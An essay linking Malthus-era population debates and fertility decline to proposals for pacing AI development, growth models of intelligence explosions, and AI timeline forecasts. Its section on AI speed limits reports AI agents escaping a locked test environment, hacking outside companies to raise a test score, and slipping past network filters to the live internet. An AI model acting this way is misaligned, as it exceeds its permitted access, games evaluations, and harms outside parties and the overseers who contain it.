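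In *A Reply to the Essay on Population* (1807), the essayist William Hazlitt objected that Malthus had imagined citizens reasonable and generous enough to give up property, yet unable to limit their families when they saw famine coming. Hazlitt thought people who could give up property could also limit their families. He also denied that sexual desire was a necessity like hunger, since many people live without sex, and custom and upbringing affect how strongly they desire it.

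Hazlitt was right about the society Godwin described, because perfectly benevolent parents would consider the burden their children placed on everyone else, even if their own share of it were tiny. But if ordinary people adopted common ownership without becoming perfectly benevolent, Malthus's point about who bears that burden would still be a serious difficulty.

Godwin's long answer of 1820, *Of Population*, was weaker than his short one. He now denied that populations could double as quickly as Malthus claimed. He used Swedish records to argue that even a healthy European population grew slowly, and he attributed America's growth mainly to immigration. But the population of the United States rose from 3.9 million in 1790 to 9.6 million in 1820, and only a few hundred thousand people, including enslaved Africans, arrived in those years. Godwin had attacked Malthus's best evidence and neglected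 his own better argument, that people who can have large families may choose not to.

### Moral restraint

Malthus changed his position in the 1803 edition. He added a check on population called moral restraint, which meant putting off marriage until one could support a family and remaining chaste until then. In the preface, he acknowledged that this check was strictly neither misery nor vice. He himself married late, in 1804 at the age of 38, and had three children. Bonar records that opponents still accused him of impudence for marrying at all.

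In 1798, Malthus argued that misery, and very probably vice, must always hold population down. After 1803, he accepted that people could in principle limit population by choice, without misery or vice, which is close to what Godwin had said in 1801. This conceded an important part of his case against Godwin. Malthus still argued that common ownership would remove the motive for restraint, and he had little hope that most people would soon practise it.

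Malthus also continued to reject contraception, partly because he thought it immoral and partly because he thought people needed the pressure of a growing family to make them work. Francis Place, a radical London tailor with fifteen children, accepted Malthus's theory of population but not his remedy. In 1822, he publicly recommended contraception so that people could marry young and still have small families.

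### Why families became smaller

French couples were already having fewer children when Condorcet wrote, and the fall continued through the nineteenth century. Birth rates in England began a lasting decline in the 1870s, and most of Europe followed within a few decades. Much of Asia and Latin America changed after 1960, often faster. In South Korea, the average fell from about six children per woman to about two in less than 25 years. These are rounded figures from the United Nations, national statistical offices and historical estimates:

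| | Children per woman, earlier | Children per woman, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | About 4.5 in 1800 | 1.6 |
| England and Wales | About 5 in the 1870s | 1.4 |
| South Korea | About 6 in 1960 | 0.75 |
| India | About 6 in 1960 | 2.0 |
| World | About 5 in 1950 | 2.2 |

A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. About two thirds of the world's people now live in countries where fertility is below that level. This fall in fertility also affects how many researchers there will be.

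Birth rates generally fell as incomes, schooling and child survival rose. Parents who expect all their children to live do not need six births to raise two or three adults. Schooling makes each child more expensive, since a child in class earns nothing. Women who can earn a good wage also give up more income when they leave work to raise children. Pensions reduce parents' need for their children's support in old age. Modern contraception made it easier to have a small family, although couples in nineteenth-century Europe limited births through withdrawal and abstinence.

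These causes changed together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Some of the best evidence concerns schooling. In *Does female schooling reduce fertility?* (2008), Una Okonkwo Osili and Bridget Terry Long studied Nigeria's expansion of free primary education in the 1970s, which reached some regions and age groups more than others. They estimated that each extra year of schooling reduced the number of children a woman had before age 25 by 0.26.

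Income and child survival cannot fully explain why birth rates fell. French birth rates began to fall while France was still poor and many children died. *The Decline of Fertility in Europe* (1986), a large study of European provinces by Ansley Coale and Susan Watkins, found that the decline started at very different levels of wealth and child mortality. Neighbouring provinces that shared a language often changed at about the same time. Couples seem to have learned from one another that they could limit their families and that it was acceptable to do so.

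Condorcet foresaw the outcome best. He expected people to limit births by choice, before hunger forced them to, and he did not assume that sexual desire would fade. He was less accurate about their motives, since he thought they would act from a sense of duty to future generations. He also wanted girls to go to school, but for reasons unrelated to birth rates.

Malthus came closer to the cause in *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), where he wrote that high wages lead to larger families in some countries and to better housing and clothing in others. He attributed the difference mainly to civil liberty and education. Families could be smaller without sexual desire weakening, so his old premise about desire still held, but the conclusion he had drawn from it was wrong. Most parents limited their families because smaller ones suited them, and the effect on the world's food supply was a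 by-product.

### AI companies ask for a speed limit

People who build AI are now discussing whether to slow a process they could speed up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for development to be slowed yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a precaution in case slowing down ever becomes necessary.

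OpenAI also supported the letter as a company. Its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". But a week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had already forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

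In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would wait until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

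The pause is good evidence that a leading company will stop expensive work without a law requiring it. But OpenAI had a specific fault to repair and could say when it would restart. Slowing down is harder when nothing has visibly broken and nobody can say how much time would be enough.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for this more difficult kind of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study models that deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

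He followed this on 30 November with a proposal for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on progress at the frontier. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic adopted some restrictions immediately. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January. It also promised that for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model for research into more capable models, although safety research can continue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

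### What a waiting period can do

Amodei recommends that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would have little effect at today's pace but much more during an intelligence explosion. The table shows how long one full cycle would take if each generation of AI helps to build the next and that work can't start until the wait is over.

| Generation time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
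|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |

The 14-day wait would make a six-month loop only 8% longer, but it would make a five-day loop nearly four times as long. Older models could keep working during the wait, so the actual delays would be smaller. But a chain in which each model helps to build its successor could have at most about 26 links a year with a 14-day wait, and about four with a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore prevent a chain in which each new model takes half as long to arrive as the one before.

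It would not limit how much better each model could be. It would also apply only when a new model is significantly more capable, so regulators would have to stop companies from splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

Late marriage slows population growth in a similar way. If couples in Malthus's thought experiment still raised 4.3 children but had them seven years later, the population would double every 31 years instead of every 25. In practice, people who marry late also tend to have fewer children. Birth rates fell as far as they did because couples chose to have fewer children, not just to have them later. Amodei's fifth principle is closer to the choice to have fewer children, since it would let the government block training or deployment above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

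### Slowing down beside a rival

Critics disagree about what is wrong with these proposals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write for their own benefit. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses making small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This would be a strong objection to rules that applied to every AI developer, but Parekh reports that Amodei's framework covers only companies at or near the frontier.

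The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that its participants should decide how fast it goes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow the race. A leading company can benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, even if its fears are sincere, so governments have good reason to write the rules themselves.

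Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic is too reluctant to slow down. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy is for Anthropic to compete at the front so that its safety practices spread to other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this also pushes those companies to build powerful AI faster, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. The company's 14-day wait gives his criticism some support. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

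Economists call that pressure a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and the numbers measure how good each result is for the first company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| First company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns a company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. If both companies therefore race, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't change these payoffs. A law that takes two points from any company that races lowers the payoffs for racing from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, so slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

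The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but at the beginning of December VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. OpenAI has reached a similar view of what is missing, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the laboratories together with government measures that change their incentives.

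The real numbers may differ from those in the table. A company that fears a disaster with its own model may prefer to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, as OpenAI did for 11 days. Investors may also reward caution. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it does not suggest that investors always punish restraint.

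A longer delay could set a company back much further. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. Companies would find it harder to accept a 90-day wait for every new model without some assurance that competitors were waiting too.

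A couple with two children did not lose their place to neighbours with six, and they had more money and time for each child. By contrast, an AI company that slows down bears most of the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer world. In this respect, AI companies are more like the couples in Malthus's thought experiment, who could leave the community to support their children, than like the families of the past two centuries.

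Malthus's solution was to make parents support their own children. The closest equivalent for AI is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety regulation. But no company can pay for damage greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent against the largest disasters. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well as liability.

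An agreement faces other obstacles. Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Companies would also have to verify that their rivals were keeping their word, which is one purpose of the evaluators he wants to place inside AI companies. But only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on very few chip makers, so governments can supervise them far more easily than they could supervise millions of families.

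### Data centres that communities refuse

People outside the companies can also hold back AI by refusing to host data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition to data centres in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In September 2025, Google withdrew plans for a site in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was to vote. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the following month. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July 2026 the push for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among Democrats in Congress.

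These refusals resemble the fall in birth rates more than the companies' proposals do. Residents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and any effect on the speed of AI research was a by-product. They had their own reasons to act and did not need anyone else's agreement.

But a town that rejects a data centre may not limit growth the way a family does when it decides against another child, because the developer may build elsewhere. When Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large project in August 2025, the developer continued with plans to build outside the city. Local refusals can slow the growth of compute only if developers run out of other places with enough electricity. A national moratorium would close off sites throughout the United States, but companies could still build abroad.

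## Population, ideas and the speed of acceleration

Malthus argued that better farming leads to more people, and Condorcet argued that more educated people make more discoveries. Together, the two claims form a feedback loop in which discoveries allow more people to live and those people make further discoveries. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled this loop and compared the model with population estimates going back a million years.

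### How the two halves fit together

The Malthusian half of Kremer's model works like the one that Ashraf and Galor later tested. Let A be the level of technology and P the number of people. If land accounts for a third of production, which he considers a generous estimate, then:

income per person = A ÷ P^(1/3)

Population growth again brings income back to a fixed level. If technology doubles, P^(1/3) must double too, so the population becomes eight times as large. Technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

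The other half of the model is close to Condorcet. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention also costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them, so technology grows twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × P

Here g is the research productivity of each person. Since the population grows about three times as fast as technology, we get:

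growth rate of population = 3 × g × P

In this model, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, rather than staying constant as in ordinary exponential growth. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.06% a year, it will grow by 0.12% a year when it reaches 200 million and by 0.24% at 400 million. The first doubling takes about 830 years, the next about 420 and the one after that about 210. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total time never exceeds about 1,670 years. The equation therefore gives singular growth, in which the population reaches infinity at a finite date.

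Malthus is right in this model that most people stay poor, and Condorcet is right that discovery speeds up.

### A million years of estimates

Kremer used 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. The table gives some of his figures.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Yearly growth in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
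| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

A straight line through all 37 points accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Each extra billion people adds about half a percentage point to yearly growth, and the line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds because it depends mostly on the large numbers of the last two centuries. When Kremer gives long periods more weight, the line accounts for only 62% of the variation. His figures also show a long stretch without acceleration. Population grew by about 0.12% a year in the thousand years before AD 1, by 0.04% in the thousand years after it, and by 0.09% between 1000 and 1500. Kremer attributes some of the slow centuries to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and he expects the model to hold only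 over very long periods. Over such periods growth did rise, from an average of less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then until AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

The early population figures are also very unreliable, because there were no censuses in 4000 BC. Kremer's main source, an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, puts the world's population that year at 7 million, while the ecologist Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. Kremer replies that early growth was tiny on any estimate, so even large errors in the population barely change the line. He also finds a similar relationship in three other sets of estimates, including Deevey's. These points are a good defence of the claim that growth sped up enormously over human history, but not of the exact equation, because we cannot check whether growth was proportional to population when we know the early population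 only to within a factor of twelve.

Later work adds less confirmation than one might expect. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the sources of the long-run figures. Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for the period before 1500, and the economist Brad DeLong combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's income estimates. DeLong (1998) reports that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950, but he cites Kremer for this result and does not retest it.

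Kremer considers whether technology could have sped itself up regardless of the number of people. He calculates that, to match the population figures, each doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. He estimates that technology did double in the decades after the Second World War, but nothing like an eightfold acceleration followed.

### Five places that lost contact

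Kremer also has a test that needs no ancient population totals. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If ideas come from people, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have developed technology faster.

By 1500, the five regions ranked in technology exactly as they did in size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools but later stopped. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. A random ranking of five places would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching their order by size.

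But five places are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, a difference Ashraf and Galor used to explain why some regions took up farming early. Kremer's equation also underestimates population density in the Americas. When he sets it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while his source estimates 0.36. The comparison supports the idea that larger populations make more discoveries, but not the precise rate in the model.

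### Where the pattern broke

In the twentieth century the population stopped following the curve. The next table compares the doubling times that Kremer's line implies with what happened.

| Growth in world population | Time implied by the line | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | About 125 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | 47 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 years | 48 years |

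Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. With today's 8.3 billion people, the line implies growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. In 1960 three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, extended a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

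A fuller version of Kremer's model allows for such a break. People need time to respond to higher incomes by having more children. As technological progress speeds up, the population can no longer grow fast enough to cancel the gains, so incomes rise. Richer parents then choose smaller families, and population growth falls without any shortage of food.

Limits on human reproduction would soon have ended the pattern anyway. The fastest growth Malthus knew of was in American farming districts that doubled their population in 15 years, or about 4.6% a year. Kremer's line reaches that rate at about 9 billion people, and a larger population would have to grow even faster.

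Only one step in the loop failed. More people still produce more ideas, but better technology no longer produces more people.

### Researchers that can be copied

AI could restore the missing step. In the model of automated research from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Unlike human researchers, they don't take twenty years to raise, and their numbers don't depend on birth rates, which fall as people get richer.

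Copies of an AI model may be less useful than people, though. Kremer assumes that each additional person is as likely as anyone else to invent something, but a thousand copies of one model may all produce the same idea. The company also decides how many copies do research, and it may earn more by using its chips to serve customers.

Restoring the step would not guarantee acceleration, since ideas could get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows. In the research equation used earlier, growth accelerates when λ, the effect of adding researchers, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Kremer's figures seem encouraging because they give a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6.

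But the ratio between these numbers comes from his assumption that technology improves by 2% a year while the population grows by 1%. He counts everyone as a possible inventor. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year instead, λ would be half of β, and the same history would imply that progress fades. Kremer's model shows how software could close the loop again, but we cannot use its long-run data to estimate how strong the new loop would be.

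### How long each turn takes

The writers of the 1790s said very little about speed. Condorcet twice wrote of what might happen "in the immensity of ages", and Malthus calculated in steps of 25 years. They had no reason to consider shorter periods, since a human generation takes decades.

Generation time, the time one full turn of a feedback loop takes, varies widely in AI. Ord lists loops that take from decades down to seconds. Engineers might need decades to replace the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Improving the method used in the first and largest phase of training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out quickly unless something else improved too.

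Ord's main result is that generation time decides whether growth can be singular. He illustrates it with an example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling. The following ones take six months, three months and so on:

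2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

However many terms we add, the total never exceeds four years. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into that time, and computers would end up infinitely fast. This is absurd, because for the twentieth doubling engineers would have to design, make and install a new generation of computers in two minutes.

Now suppose that no step can be shorter than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but now it takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. The table shows the effect of this minimum and of two longer ones.

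| Shortest possible step | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | 4,096 times a year |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 4 times a year |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 2 times a year |

With any minimum time per step, growth speeds up for a while and then becomes exponential. Larger gains per step cannot make it singular. A system that scored 10 and squared its score every year would reach 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, but the score would still be finite on every date. If the steps shorten quickly enough, though, adding even one point each time gives singular growth.

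The steps also have to shrink fast enough. Steps of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Growth is singular only if the step times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects a real explosion to have several phases. Growth would rise from its human-led rate to a much faster machine-led one, continue at that rate for a time, and level off as it approached some ceiling.

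An explosion could still be fast. In the example with shrinking fractions of a year, AI would complete a thousand steps in about seven and a half years. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and nothing accelerated after that, each year would bring a decade of progress. Many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion would remain.

It is also hard to tell from early growth which kind of process is under way. Suppose AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, as it might at the start of singular growth. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability will multiply about 310 times in the first year but remain finite on every date.

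### What forecasters expect

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

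Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this they calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
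| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Most of these estimates rely on recent data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. METR would not be surprised if the company's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace. If we use METR's lower estimate for all developers together and attribute the same share of the increase to AI, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

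The result also surprised the forecasters. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Such a surprise can mean that the model, the measurement, or both were wrong, and Lifland and colleagues responded mostly by changing the forecast.

The AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland,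 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only a slight further change, but a sharp one followed three months later. Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives, and this group does so openly, but anyone who plans around its latest date should expect it to move again, in either direction.

Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical and estimate that the loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Both groups could be right, because they address different questions. A company could automate all its research in 2027, yet ideas could become harder to find faster than its AI researchers improve. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while the effect on other work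 remained modest.

Davidson and Houlden thought a software-driven jump would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, and might fit in more than ten. If software efficiency normally triples every year, three years of progress is a 27-fold gain and ten years is a 59,000-fold gain. Even people who expect a jump are therefore very unsure how large it would be.

Panels that include people outside the field are a useful comparison. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, how likely automated research was to cause rapid acceleration. The panel answered for several hypothetical test results, which is valuable because it shows what evidence would change people's minds before anyone has seen it. However, both groups were too small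 to be representative, and a good record on elections or wars may not carry over to an event without precedent.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger, three-year panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast those effects will come. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, and that when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

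One of the panel's forecasts fits badly with an explosion that spreads to the whole economy. The world's largest data centres had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert forecast was 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster forecast was 86. The experts' figure implies growth of about 17% a year, which is fast for a power-hungry industry but far slower than the growth in the table of shrinking steps. An explosion confined to software could still happen, because it would use existing chips.

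Specialists at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, disagreed about how likely rapid acceleration was. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, still treats automated AI research as a possible source of major strategic surprise.

### A distant limit and the next five years

Many objections to rapid AI progress are about its eventual limit, but these forecasts cover the next few years. Suppose that AI software can become at most a million times as efficient as it is now. If efficiency triples every year, developers reach that limit in about twelve and a half years. At twice that pace it takes a little over six years, and at ten times the pace about fifteen months.

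After five years, software would be 243 times as efficient at the ordinary pace and 59,000 times as efficient at double that pace. At the tenfold pace, it would have reached the limit more than three years earlier. The claim that AI cannot improve forever is true in all three cases, so we cannot use it to tell which one we are in.

The length of each step, or generation time, would be more informative. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the first phase of training and for later training on answers that a computer can check. If those times fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, outsiders would know that the loop was speeding up. If the times stopped falling at three months, outsiders would then need to find out whether chips, experiments or human decisions were holding them there.
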